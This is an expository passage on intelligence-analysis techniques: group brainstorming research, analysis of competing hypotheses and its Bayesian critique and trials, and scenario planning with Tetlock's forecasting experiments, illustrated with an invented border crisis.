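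In 2016, Stéphanie Marion and Craig Thorley combined 75 results from 64 studies and found that collaborative inhibition was robust. It was greater in larger groups, in free-flowing discussion and among people who did not know each other. Memory Key's *Does collaboration disrupt retrieval strategies?* mentions a study in which pairs of friends recalled more than other pairs, perhaps because friends give each other more specific cues. Marion and Thorley also found that people who had recalled material with others generally remembered more of it when they were later tested alone. This is a good reason for analysts to return to their desks after a meeting and write down what else occurs to them.

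Dividing the question might reduce both collaborative inhibition and free riding. In a 1982 study by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, people thought of more uses for an object when they believed each member of the group had a different object. A team working on the border case could have one analyst list military explanations, another domestic ones and a third diplomatic ones before they share their lists. However, nobody may be responsible for listing explanations that fall between these subjects.

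### Writing, reading and taking breaks

The most direct fix is to stop making people take turns. Diehl and Stroebe cite a 1974 study by Warren Street in which three-person groups produced more ideas when each member wrote down their own than when they all dictated them to one person. Diehl and Stroebe advise having people develop ideas individually and then meet to discuss and evaluate them. The *Primer* removes the wait in a similar way, since twelve people can write at once. Groups that large would work poorly for a discussion, because each person would have to wait for eleven others.

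Writing ideas down preserves them, but this does not show that contact with other people adds anything. Stroebe and Diehl reviewed remedies for the problems of group brainstorming in 1994 and concluded that even the best had only brought group members up to the level they would have reached alone. They attributed the continued faith in group discussion to an "illusion of group effectivity". In a 1992 study with Georgios Abakoumkin, they had found that memory might be a source of this illusion, because people who had brainstormed together tended to believe that other members' ideas had also occurred to them.

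Later experiments found conditions in which contact does help. In 2000, Paul Paulus and Huei-Chuan Yang had groups write ideas on slips of paper and pass them around, and they produced more ideas than nominal groups. The same year, Karen Dugosh, Paulus and colleagues played recordings of other people's ideas to individuals as they brainstormed. Those who heard the ideas could produce more of their own, during the recording and afterwards. The benefit depended on how closely people attended to the ideas, how many they heard and whether the recording contained irrelevant material.

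Electronic brainstorming lets people type at the same time and read each other's contributions whenever they like. In a 1993 experiment by Alan Dennis and Joseph Valacich, electronic groups of twelve produced more ideas than nominal groups of twelve, whose members worked alone and had their ideas pooled. Electronic groups of six did no better than nominal groups of the same size. A 2007 meta-analysis by Darleen DeRosa and colleagues similarly found that electronic groups outperformed nominal groups when they were large but did worse when they were small. More people supply more varied cues, and on a computer they don't have to wait their turn. *Electronic Brainstorming: The Illusion of Productivity* questions whether the method is better than working alone.

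For intelligence work, Heuer and Pherson recommend having many people contribute ideas through a wiki, a shared website that anyone in the group can edit. A small team would then evaluate the results and write the report.

Reading other people's ideas can also narrow the range of topics people think about. According to *Brainstorming in Virtual Teams*, groups tend to generate ideas on fewer topics than individuals do. For an analyst, this may be worse than having few ideas, since twenty notes on different kinds of exercise would not make up for having none on the brigades' loyalty. A sensible order would be to write alone without looking at the wall, read what the others have written, and then write alone again. Members also work alone at the end of the Defense Intelligence Agency's procedure, but they use that time to judge the ideas they already have.

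Short breaks can also help, according to a 2006 study by Paulus and colleagues. Unlike the harmful wait to speak, which interrupts a productive line of thought, a break during a lull comes when that line has run out and may help people return with a new one. The Defense Intelligence Agency's advice to stop when the ideas dry up fits this explanation.

### What the experiments mean for analysts

In a 2023 review of three structured techniques, the psychologist Markus Denzler concluded that research supports brainstorming and devil's advocacy (arguing against the prevailing view), but not analysis of competing hypotheses. For brainstorming, this is true only of some versions. The experiments support having people write down ideas, read each other's and take breaks, but they give little support to what most people would call brainstorming, where a group sits around a table and talks.

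Heuer and Pherson claim that each step of a structured technique typically produces more new ideas than "any unstructured group process". That may well be true, but an unstructured group is a weak baseline. A manager who can spare six analysts for an hour needs to know whether they would produce more ideas in a structured meeting than by writing separately at their desks.

Coulthart's review of the research also rated the evidence for brainstorming as moderate to strong, but found that face-to-face collaboration reduces creativity. Both findings can be true if the benefit comes from the instructions and the writing rather than the conversation. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs* reports an experiment with 21 graduate students of intelligence, which also found that working face to face reduced creativity. Of all these experiments, it comes closest to testing working analysts, but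 it was very small.

Most of the other participants were students spending a few minutes on questions that required no special knowledge, such as what would happen if everyone had an extra thumb on each hand. Analysts from different offices have less knowledge in common than such students do, so a colleague's note is more likely to tell them something new. A nominal group would also collect the analysts' different facts, but someone would still have to see the general's dismissal next to the promotions and connect the two. Studies that only count ideas don't measure whether anyone makes such connections.

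A long list is also of little use if the group discards the right item. In a 2006 experiment by Eric Rietzschel, Bernard Nijstad and Wolfgang Stroebe, nominal groups produced more ideas than talking groups, and more original ones. But when the groups selected their best ideas, the nominal groups' selections were no better, and neither kind of group chose better than chance. Analysts should therefore keep the whole list after the vote and return to it when new evidence arrives, especially to the notes that fit no category.

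None of these experiments tracked ideas through to a final judgment. A better test would give analysts the evidence from a past case whose explanation is now known, and randomly assign them to talk, write notes to post on a wall, or work alone. Researchers would then check whether the true explanation appeared on the list, whether it survived the vote, and how probable the analysts finally judged it.

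## Analysis of competing hypotheses

After brainstorming explanations, analysts have to judge each one against the evidence. One of the best-known techniques for this is analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which Heuer developed for CIA analysts working on particularly difficult problems. He gives instructions for it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of his book.

Heuer thought that most analysts pick the answer they suspect is right, check whether the evidence supports it, and look no further if it does. But much of that evidence may fit other explanations just as well. Judging all the explanations together would reveal this, but he writes that it is "beyond the mental capabilities of most people" to keep three to seven hypotheses in working memory while noting how each piece of information fits each one. He claims that a matrix makes the comparison possible.

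### The eight steps

Heuer's procedure runs as follows:

1. List the possible hypotheses, with help from a group of analysts who have different perspectives.
2. List the significant evidence and arguments for and against each hypothesis.
3. Draw a matrix with the hypotheses across the top and the evidence down the side. Work across each row, rating how consistent that item is with each hypothesis.
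4. Reconsider the hypotheses, and move evidence that does not help to distinguish between them to a separate list.
5. Work down the columns and draw tentative conclusions, trying to disprove each hypothesis rather than prove it.
6. Check how far the conclusion depends on a few critical items, and what would follow if they were wrong or misleading.
7. Report how likely all the hypotheses are, not just the leading one.
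8. List future events that would show things taking a different course.

The evidence in step 2 includes the analysts' own assumptions and the absence of anything they would expect to see if a hypothesis were true. In the border case, the army moved blood supplies forward before its last real offensive. If it has not done so this time, that belongs on the list as evidence against an invasion.

Missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only if analysts could expect to see it. In 1998, US intelligence agencies reported no indication that India would soon test nuclear weapons before India tested them. Heuer argues that analysts using ACH would certainly have considered the hypothesis that India was hiding its preparations, and would have asked whether they could detect a hidden test. This is easier to say in hindsight, since someone would first have had to list that hypothesis.

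In step 3, analysts look for diagnostic evidence, which is more probable under one hypothesis than under another. Heuer compares ordinary evidence to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but learn little about which illness it is.

The table shows invented ratings for the border case. It uses the scale from later versions of ACH, which runs from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent).

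| Evidence | Exercise | Pressure on the neighbor | Invasion | Response to a threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel trucks | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ministry statement about training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Canceled leave | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Source who predicts war | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Unusual rail traffic | −1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Same units came two autumns ago | 2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Sum of negative ratings | −4 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

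In step 4, the analyst removes the first two rows because they fit every hypothesis equally well. The ministry would probably talk about training no matter what it was planning. In step 5, the hypothesis of pressure on the neighbor ranks first because it has the least evidence against it.

Step 6 then shows how fragile this result is. The only evidence against the three leading hypotheses is the deployment two autumns ago. If that report was about different units, all three tie at zero, so that report is the first thing to recheck. Few people would notice this while holding twenty-four judgments in their heads. Heuer says analysts often discover that their conclusions rest on very few items, rather than on the mass of information they thought they were using.

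### What the scoring leaves out

Invasion's three ratings of 2 in this matrix do not affect its score. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, give a starker example. Suppose five items of evidence earn hypothesis A ratings of 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, and hypothesis B ratings of 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. A scores −2 and B scores −1. ACH therefore ranks B first, although four of the five items fit A very well and only one supports B.

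Heuer ignored supporting evidence because analysts can find plenty of it for almost any reasonable hypothesis, and no amount of it proves the hypothesis true. But a single inconsistent item may be enough to reject a hypothesis. He took this principle from the scientific method, which he describes as eliminating hypotheses and tentatively accepting those that survive.

Mandel and colleagues reply that this may misapply the philosopher Karl Popper's ideas about science. Popper was writing about universal claims such as "all swans are white", which one black swan disproves. Intelligence questions are usually about particular cases, such as whether Iran is developing a nuclear weapon, and one conflicting report seldom settles them.

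Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, uses support as well as contradiction. For two hypotheses it is

odds of A over B after the evidence = odds before × P(E | A)/P(E | B),

where P(E | A) is the probability of seeing the evidence if A is true. To apply the rule to the example, the ratings have to become probabilities. The figures below are one plausible choice.

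| Item | Probability if A is true | Probability if B is true |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Third | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Fourth | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Fifth | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| All five together | 0.041 | 0.0225 |

The last row multiplies the five figures, which is correct if the items are independent of one another once we know which hypothesis is true. If A and B were equally likely at the start, A now has a probability of about 65 percent, so ACH wrongly ranks B above A.

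Heuer's rule works better when the contradicting evidence nearly rules out a hypothesis. If the fifth item had a probability of only 0.01 under A, the probability of A would fall to about 15 percent. The two hypotheses would be equally likely if the item's probability under A were about 0.055. Counting only the negative ratings is therefore a reasonable shortcut only if a −2 means "nearly impossible" rather than "rather unlikely".

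Ignoring evidence that supports a hypothesis also loses the information in items that are only mildly diagnostic. Suppose five independent items each have a probability of 0.9 under one hypothesis and 0.5 under another. An analyst might rate all five as consistent with both hypotheses, yet together they multiply the odds in favor of the first by nearly 19.

Another objection is that ACH has no step for base rates, meaning how common each possibility was before the evidence came in. If A had started with a probability of 20 percent instead of 50, the evidence in the table would raise it to only 31 percent, and B would still lead. An analyst could add a row for the base rate, but none of the steps calls for one.

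ACH also does not define "consistent". The term could refer to the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, or just a feeling that the two go together.

Even analysts who agree on the meaning may use the scale differently. Suppose three analysts agree that five items count weakly against A and that three items count more strongly against B. All three give A five ratings of −1, for a total of −5. The first gives B three ratings of −2, for a total of −6, and ranks A first. The second gives B two ratings of −2 and one of −1, and gets a tie. The third saves −2 for overwhelming evidence, gives B three ratings of −1, and ranks B first.

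Some of these criticisms apply more to the later scoring than to Heuer's chapter. He called the count of minuses "only a rough ranking" and insisted that the analyst, not the matrix, must decide. He also suggested that analysts could fill the cells with the probability of seeing each item if the hypothesis were true, which Bayes' rule requires, but he gave no method for combining these probabilities.

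### A trial with fifty analysts

Mandel and colleagues tested ACH on 50 British intelligence analysts who were attending a training course. They had worked as analysts for 14 months on average. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to learn ACH and then use it on a test problem. The other half did the problem before their ACH training and could approach it however they liked.

In the problem, a government had captured a man from a region with four tribes, and the analysts had to judge how likely he was to belong to each. The Acanda, Bango, Conda and Dengo made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the population. The analysts learned how common 12 characteristics were in each tribe and which of them the man had. For example, he was under 40, as were 90 percent of the Conda and Dengo but only 10 percent of the Acanda and Bango.

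Bayes' rule, with the characteristics treated as independent, gives probabilities of 8 percent for Acanda, 15 for Bango, 46 for Conda and 31 for Dengo. If every tribe were the same size, the same evidence would give Acanda 36 percent and Conda 33, so a person who ignores the base rates would rank Acanda first when it is actually the least likely.

| Measure | ACH group | Control group | Perfect score |
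|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four probabilities | 1.77 | 1.54 | 1 |
| Mean absolute error | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Correlation with the correct order of the tribes | 0.29 | 0.24 | 1 |
| Correlation of usefulness ratings with the norm | 0.68 | 0.17 | 1 |

The mean absolute error is the average gap between an analyst's probability and the correct one, so an error of 0.21 means 21 percentage points. The group using ACH did slightly worse on this measure and on the total, where both groups showed a large unpacking effect, but neither difference was statistically significant. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference in error ran from 2 points in favor of ACH to 11 points against it, so any benefit from ACH on this problem was probably small.

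Both groups did badly. Ignoring the evidence and answering 25 percent for every tribe would have given an error of only 0.135. The analysts' answers were closer to the truth than random numbers, which would have had an error of 0.33, but their totals were so far above 100 percent that their error was greater than 0.135.

ACH helped analysts recognize which characteristics were useful. The researchers compared the analysts' ratings with probability gain, which is how much a fact improves the chance of guessing correctly. Someone who knows only the sizes of the tribes should guess Dengo and will be right 45 percent of the time. Learning whether the man is under 40 raises this to 58.5 percent, while learning whether he has a job raises it only to 45.5 percent. The ACH group's ratings followed probability gain far more closely than the control group's, and the difference was highly significant.

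Yet ACH users who rated the characteristics well were no more accurate about the tribes. In the control group, better ratings went with smaller errors (a correlation of −0.42). Mandel and colleagues suggest that working across the rows of the matrix draws attention to how useful each item is, but that adding up the negative scores discards much of this information. They had not predicted the result and say others should try to reproduce it.

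The trial provides little evidence about memory. The control group had two pages of blank paper and all the information in front of them, so the trial compared one written method with whatever other written methods the analysts chose. Analysts who had to work in their heads might have done much worse than either group.

Defenders of ACH can also object that intelligence analysts rarely receive exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues respond that they see no reason for ACH to work better on harder problems if it fails on this one. Their response is persuasive about the scoring rule, which does not improve when the evidence is less clear. It is less persuasive about ACH as a way to keep track of evidence, because analysts need little help with that when all the facts fit on a page.

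### How the analysts used the technique

The same 50 analysts also wrote down how they worked. In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) reviewed these notes and found that many people in the control group had used part of ACH on their own. Twenty of the 25 reorganized the information, and 16 of these drew a matrix, so analysts evidently see the use of a table without training.

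Training in ACH made analysts more thorough. In the ACH group, 23 of 25 analysts identified all 12 items of evidence as relevant, compared with 17 of 25 in the control group. Fifteen analysts in the ACH group checked how sensitive their conclusions were to a change in assumptions, compared with only one in the control group. These results fit Heuer's claim that the procedure helps people keep all the evidence in view, although some analysts in the control group may have deliberately left out items they thought unimportant.

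Other parts of the procedure worked less well. Only 3 analysts in the ACH group used the base rates, compared with 13 in the control group. The steps may have taken up attention that analysts would otherwise have given to the sizes of the tribes. Only one of the 25 ACH users applied the rating scale consistently from one item to the next. In nine cases, the final conclusion did not match the analyst's own matrix.

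Most ACH users also ignored the rule about negative ratings. Five of the 25 counted only the evidence against each hypothesis, while 19 added up the evidence on both sides, in line with Bayes' rule. The trial therefore tested ACH as analysts use it after a half-day course, not as Heuer designed it. The British Ministry of Defence's handbook also departs from his design by having analysts score, from 0 to 4, how probable each item of evidence would be under each hypothesis, and add up all the scores.

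Among ACH users, 9 of 25 chose the right tribe, as did 8 of 24 control analysts. Both rates are about one in three, compared with one in four for random guessing. The ACH group produced far more ties, partly because analysts using a five-point scale can give the same rating to probabilities such as 60 and 75 percent. In that group, 20 of 25 analysts ranked at least two tribes equally.

ACH also aims to reduce confirmation bias by making analysts look for evidence against their conclusions, including future evidence. In step 8, eighteen ACH users listed 68 events to watch for, of which 22 would support their conclusion, 19 would count against it, and 27 could do either. The untrained analysts showed little confirmation bias anyway. Each considered all four tribes, and most weighed the evidence on both sides.

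### Correcting and averaging judgments

Mandel and colleagues also tried to improve the analysts' answers after collecting them. Their first method adjusted each person's four probabilities to add up to 100 percent while changing them as little as possible. For example, probabilities of 20, 30, 40 and 30 percent add up to 120, so the method subtracts 5 points from each to get 15, 25, 35 and 25.

This correction cut the average error across both groups from 0.23 to 0.15. The simpler method of dividing each probability by the total would have cut it to 0.13. Correcting the totals also removed nearly all of the difference in accuracy between the ACH and control groups, so the extra error in the ACH group came mostly from probabilities that added up to too much.

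The researchers then averaged the corrected probabilities of all 50 analysts, which reduced the error to 0.09, 61 percent below its starting value. Averaging the probabilities of only three analysts gave most of the benefit. Giving more weight to analysts whose original probabilities came closer to adding up to 100 percent did not help.

Part of the improvement is mechanical. When many sets of random numbers are averaged, the averages all move toward 25 percent, which happens to give a fairly small error on this problem. But the analysts' average had an even smaller error, and it also put the tribes in the right order more often as the group grew. Averaging more random numbers did not improve the order, so the analysts' estimates must have contained some real knowledge.

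Agencies could use similar methods on real forecasts. The Canadian analysts mentioned earlier were underconfident, so moving their probabilities further from 50 percent would have improved their calibration. The US intelligence agencies have also run a classified prediction market, which combines analysts' estimates into a single forecast. In 2018, B. J. Stastny and Paul Lehner found that the market was substantially more accurate than conventional reports on the same questions.

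That comparison is less clear than it looks because the reports mostly expressed likelihood in words, so readers had to estimate the probability each report implied. These readers' own forecasts, made after reading the reports, were slightly more accurate than the market's.

Correction and averaging take little of an analyst's time and do not require anyone to remember more, but unlike a matrix, they leave no record of the reasoning.

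### Other trials of ACH

The first experiment on ACH was more encouraging. Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a paper for the Joint Military Intelligence College in 2000. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006), Folker found that ACH offered a significant advantage. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the results as mixed, because ACH helped analysts find the right answer to one problem but not another. Both problems had fewer than 20 items of evidence.

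Cheikes and colleagues, who ran the Mitre experiment described earlier, say that one goal of the matrix is to overcome the limits of memory. A journal published the experiment in 2008, with Paul Lehner as first author. Its 24 participants, half of whom had worked as intelligence analysts, studied the 1989 explosion on the battleship USS *Iowa*. The three hypotheses were that a crew member had rammed the powder bags in too hard, that friction had set off the powder, and that a sailor had planted a device.

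The participants received 60 items of evidence by email in four rounds of 15. After each round they divided 100 points among the hypotheses to show their confidence. The ACH group rated every item on a matrix as it came in, while the others read the evidence and filled in the matrix only at the end. The first two rounds favored the ramming and sabotage hypotheses, and all the evidence against any hypothesis came in the last two. By the researchers' count, the friction hypothesis had the least evidence against it.

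The researchers measured confirmation bias as the correlation between participants' confidence in a hypothesis and how much they thought the next round of evidence favored it. Among participants with no experience of intelligence work, the correlation was 0.77 without ACH and 0.19 with it, a statistically significant drop. Experienced analysts showed less bias to begin with. Their correlation was 0.18 without ACH and 0.30 with it, which was not a significant difference.

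These figures come from groups of only five or seven people. The statistical test also treated each person's nine pairs of ratings as separate observations, which makes the result look firmer than it is. ACH did not significantly change how far people moved toward the friction hypothesis as the evidence against the other two came in.

Martha Whitesmith reported a further test of ACH in 2019, with 7 people from British intelligence and 39 staff and students from King's College London. ACH did not reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people saw the evidence. Because ACH is meant to keep all the evidence in view, it might have been expected to weaken the effect of order.

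In a 2020 experiment by Christopher Karvetski, David Mandel and Daniel Irwin, 147 Canadians judged the probabilities of three hypotheses before and after using ACH. Afterwards, their probabilities were less consistent with one another, and their judgments were no more accurate than a control group's. Averages of their judgments were also less accurate after ACH than before.

The participants also tended to rate two perfectly correlated facts as if they were independent, and did so more when the researchers made the overlap obvious. A matrix may therefore make analysts more likely to count the same evidence twice, as well as hide that they have done so.

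*Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) used evidence meant to resemble that in real intelligence reports more closely. Researchers recruited 227 Canadian graduates online to judge whether the suspects in six graffiti cases were gang members or street artists. Each case included a background check, which described one of the two as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with official reliability ratings. Before seeing the cases, the participants gave the probability they attached to each of these terms.

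Since the cases had no correct answers, the researchers checked whether people's judgments were consistent with each other. They found no advantage for ACH on any test. In both groups, the two probabilities added up to more than 100 percent, and people were too cautious. After the researchers corrected the totals, people's answers were 13 points from 50–50 on average, whereas their own assessments of the evidence implied 33 points.

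The six cases included three pairs that were identical except that the two hypotheses were swapped. ACH is meant to make reasoning more systematic, but it did not make people's answers more consistent within these pairs. Their answers differed by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051).

The ACH users also gave weight to worthless evidence. If an informant is as likely to be wrong as right, a claim that a suspect is a gang member should not affect the ratings. Such a claim still moved the ratings about a third as far as one from a perfectly reliable informant.

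Enide Maegherman and colleagues tried ACH in a legal setting with 191 law students, who read about a suspect and chose what further evidence to collect. Some had learned the technique, and others had only received information about cognitive biases. Both groups mostly asked questions that could clear the suspect, and both thought the suspect less likely to be guilty afterwards. ACH made no difference to these judgments. Only about a third of those trained in it said they had used the matrix, so the experiment is better evidence about the training than about the matrix.

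Another experiment examined the layout of the matrix. The researchers gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same ratings in one of three forms: a matrix with the hypotheses in columns, as in ACH; a matrix with the hypotheses in rows; or a paragraph for each hypothesis. People who saw the hypotheses in rows were the least likely to rely only on supporting evidence, possibly because they could read all the evidence about one hypothesis from left to right before moving to the next, instead of comparing several at once. If so, Heuer's layout may strain working memory more than necessary.

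### The reviews and the amount of evidence

In a 2017 review of twelve structured techniques, Coulthart judged ACH "to be effective" and its evidence base highly credible. Mandel and colleagues call this conclusion unwarranted. At the time, the evidence consisted mainly of Folker's mixed results, the *Iowa* experiment and a few small studies that could not isolate the effect of ACH. In one of these, all nine groups of students used the technique, so there was no comparison group. Others compared ACH with techniques that are not mainly for testing hypotheses.

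Most of the better evidence came after Folker's experiment. In 2024, Mandel and a co-author reviewed seven articles describing six experiments, not including Folker's. They concluded that ACH as a whole does little or nothing to improve the quality of judgments and may even harm it, though some parts of the procedure might help. They advised agencies against requiring the technique or training in it.

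The later review has stronger evidence behind it but is not independent of that evidence, because Mandel was an author of four of the seven articles, covering three of the six experiments. Only about 69 of the roughly 685 participants had worked in intelligence. Still, the experiments by other researchers did not find better accuracy with ACH either, and nobody has produced a large trial that favors it.

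The CIA's *Primer* recommends ACH particularly for large bodies of evidence, but the reviewers could not determine whether it helps with them. The graffiti cases needed six ratings each, and the tribe problem needed 48. In both experiments, the control groups could look at all the information while they made their judgments.

The *Iowa* experiment came closest, with 60 items and three hypotheses, or 180 ratings. But nobody has established for certain what caused the explosion, so the researchers could not measure accuracy. The participants worked by email and could presumably look back at earlier rounds, so even the group without a matrix did not have to rely on memory alone.

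Cheikes and colleagues point out that real problems can involve hundreds or thousands of items of evidence. A matrix with 500 items and five hypotheses would have 2,500 cells, far too many to take in at a glance, so analysts would have to group or discard evidence before they could use the matrix to see what matters.

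## Alternative futures

Analysis of competing hypotheses suits questions that already have an answer, such as why a government moved two brigades to its border. It is less useful for asking what will happen if a negotiation fails, because the people involved have not yet decided what they will do. For such questions, analysts often write alternative futures, a set of different, internally consistent accounts of how a situation could develop. Planners usually call each account a scenario. When RAND's reviewers looked for structured techniques in finished papers, they found scenarios most often.

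### From nuclear war to oil prices

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND, wrote imagined accounts of how a nuclear war might begin and unfold, and borrowed the word "scenario" from the film business. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, trace the wider practice of scenario planning to US and French government agencies, which began using it in the same decade for policies with very long-lasting effects. Shell was the first company known to have adopted it, in the late 1960s. According to McKiernan (2016), in *Prospective thinking scenario planning meets neuroscience*, Ted Newland brought the idea to the oil company, and Pierre Wack and other planners refined it.

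Shell, which used scenarios, coped well with the sudden rise in oil prices in 1973, and other companies took notice. By 1981, 38 percent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, said they used scenarios. Shell's success is weak evidence that scenarios help, since nobody knows how the company would have done without them. A later study found that companies using scenarios grew faster and were more profitable, but Phadnis and colleagues point out that stronger companies may be more likely to take up scenario planning.

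### Four futures for the border

The intelligence version, which the CIA's *Primer* calls alternative futures analysis, has six main steps:

1. Settle on a question about the future.
2. Have a group of experts list the forces that could affect the answer.
3. Choose the two forces that are most important and most uncertain, and give each two opposite endpoints.
4. Cross the two forces to form four quadrants.
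5. Write a story for each quadrant that explains how it could come about.
6. List indicators for each story. An indicator is an observable event, listed in advance, that would suggest a particular development is under way.

Suppose analysts ask how the border crisis could develop over the next year. They list six forces: the negotiation, the government's control of its army, the economy, the neighbor's rearmament, the attitude of a larger ally, and the winter weather. Winter matters a great deal because snow closes the mountain passes, but this happens every year, so it belongs in all four stories. The ally's attitude is hard to predict but would have little effect on the crisis. The analysts choose the negotiation and the government's control of the army.

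| | Firm control of the army | Weak control of the army |
|---|---|---|
| **Talks succeed** | Orderly return | Stranded brigades |
| **Talks fail** | Planned attack | Unplanned war |

The stories might run as follows:

- *Orderly return.* The two governments sign a border agreement in spring. The ministry declares the exercise a success and brings both brigades home by autumn.
- *Stranded brigades.* The governments sign, but the brigade commanders think their side has given away too much and refuse to leave. The government is afraid to force them, so it announces that the exercise will continue.
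- *Planned attack.* The leaders decide that talking will get them nothing. They call up reserves, move medical supplies forward and seize a strip of territory once the passes are clear.
- *Unplanned war.* Nobody in the capital orders an attack. A patrol comes under fire, a commander answers with artillery, and the government learns of it hours later and cannot stop the fighting.

The fourth story combines a failed negotiation with disloyal commanders. An analyst who treated "invasion" and "the government distrusts these brigades" as rival explanations of the deployment might not have thought of it. Crossing the forces makes the analyst consider combinations, including those that seem odd. The method works less well if the two forces are closely related. For example, if a failed negotiation would turn the army against the government, the analysts have in effect chosen one force twice, and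 two of their quadrants will be nearly empty.

Like evidence, an indicator is diagnostic only if it is more likely in some futures than in others. Heuer and Pherson's handbook includes a procedure for checking this, called the Indicator Validator. *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* quotes their warning that a good set of indicators is harder to develop than it might seem. The analysts could check their own indicators with a table like this one.

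| Possible indicator | Orderly return | Stranded brigades | Planned attack | Unplanned war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators set a date for signing | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A brigade commander publicly contradicts the ministry | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| The army opens a field hospital within 50 kilometers of the border | Unlikely | Unlikely | Likely | Unlikely |
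| Trains carry heavy equipment away from the border | Likely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| The ministry says the troops are training | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely |

The analysts should delete the last row because it is worthless as a warning. Each of the first two rows separates the futures along one of the two forces, so together they can point to a single quadrant. If the negotiators set a date and a commander then attacks the deal on television, the analysts should think about stranded brigades. The phrase "within 50 kilometers" also matters, because analysts could disagree about whether a vaguer entry, such as "medical preparations increase", had happened.

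### Why a few stories are easier to remember

If each of the six forces can go one of two ways, they can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways, and ten forces would give 1,024 combinations. Nobody can keep so many combinations in mind, but most people can remember four short stories, because the events in each are linked by cause and effect. A name such as "stranded brigades" works as a chunk that brings back the signing, the refusal and the false announcement together.

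Practitioners have arrived at a similar number without starting from laboratory estimates of working memory. *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015), from the risk analysis company RANE, recommends two to five scenarios because people start to confuse them when there are more than five. It warns against three, since readers tend to pick the most moderate one and forget the others, and calls four a good number.

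Each quadrant covers 16 of the 64 combinations, but its story describes only one of them. The analysts may have assumed in all four stories, without saying so, that the larger ally stays out. If the ally sends troops, none of the stories will match events, even though those events still fall inside one of the quadrants. Analysts can guard against this by keeping the full list of forces next to the stories and occasionally checking whether a discarded force has become more important.

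### Misremembered forecasts

A written list of indicators also records what the analyst expected, which people remember poorly. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) tested this with students at two Israeli universities. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, the students estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes of a trip, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates, or to reconstruct any they had forgotten. The students then said which events they believed had happened.

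About three-quarters of the students mostly remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months, but the second figure counts some students twice because they answered about both trips. The difference is just short of statistical significance. The bias was much weaker for events students thought had not happened, with only 57 percent mostly remembering lower probabilities than they had given, a share not clearly different from chance.

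The researchers fitted a line to the typical answers for events that students believed had happened:

remembered probability = 54 + 0.37 × original probability (in percent).

Someone who had originally said 30 percent would therefore remember saying about 65. Some of the points used to draw this line come from five or fewer answers, so it is only a rough guide. Ordinary forgetting cannot explain most of the shift, because when the researchers combined all the events, whether or not they had happened, an original 30 percent was remembered as only about 35.

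About 10 percent of the events that the students had given no chance took place, by their own account, but they remembered hardly any such surprises. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people who forget how often events surprised them have little reason to change how they make predictions. An analyst who gave unplanned war a 10 percent chance, but later remembers having expected it, will not ask what he or she missed.

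Making a prediction did not protect the students' memories of it. Other students, who had made no predictions, showed much the same bias when they had to say what they would have predicted. The written answers would have corrected the first group at once, but the students could not look at them. Analysts should date their list of indicators and include the probabilities, since a list of events alone does not show how likely they thought each one was. Even then, they could take false reassurance from the list if war approached in a way they had not listed.

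### Tetlock's experiments

The strongest evidence against scenarios as an aid to forecasting comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected political forecasts from experts for about twenty years. In his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, he reported experiments in which people judged the probabilities of different futures and then worked through detailed scenarios of how those futures could come about. One set of questions was about whether Canada would break up, and another was about the Japanese economy. Participants included specialists in each subject and "dilettantes", educated professionals whose expertise was in other fields.

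According to Econlib (2006), the experts' probabilities added up to about 100 percent before the exercise. Afterwards, the average total for the Canadian futures was 158 percent. People had also raised their probabilities for events that did not happen, which made their forecasts less accurate.

According to LeCompte's review of Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment*, specialists inflated their probabilities more than dilettantes did, and scenarios of change inflated them more than scenarios in which things stayed the same. More detail made the inflation worse. Tetlock also distinguished "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea, from "foxes", who draw on many ideas and doubt their own conclusions. Foxes were generally the better forecasters, but the exercises misled them more, apparently because they were more willing to take an unfamiliar story seriously.

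Part of the explanation is the unpacking effect, since a scenario exercise divides the future into parts and describes each one vividly. Tetlock also cites limited mental capacity. As people follow one path to Canada's collapse into more specific branches, "it becomes increasingly taxing to keep all the other logical possibilities in focus." Scenario exercises should reduce the load on working memory, but they can fill it with a single story instead.

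Detail is what makes a story easy to remember, but it also makes the story less probable. Suppose the talks have a 50 percent chance of failing. If they fail, there is a 40 percent chance that a patrol comes under fire. If that happens, there is a 30 percent chance that the commander responds without orders, and then a 50 percent chance that the capital cannot stop the fighting. The probability of the whole story is

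0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.03,

or 3 percent. A reader who finds each step believable may put the story far higher. Judging that a combination of events is more probable than one of those events alone is called the conjunction fallacy.

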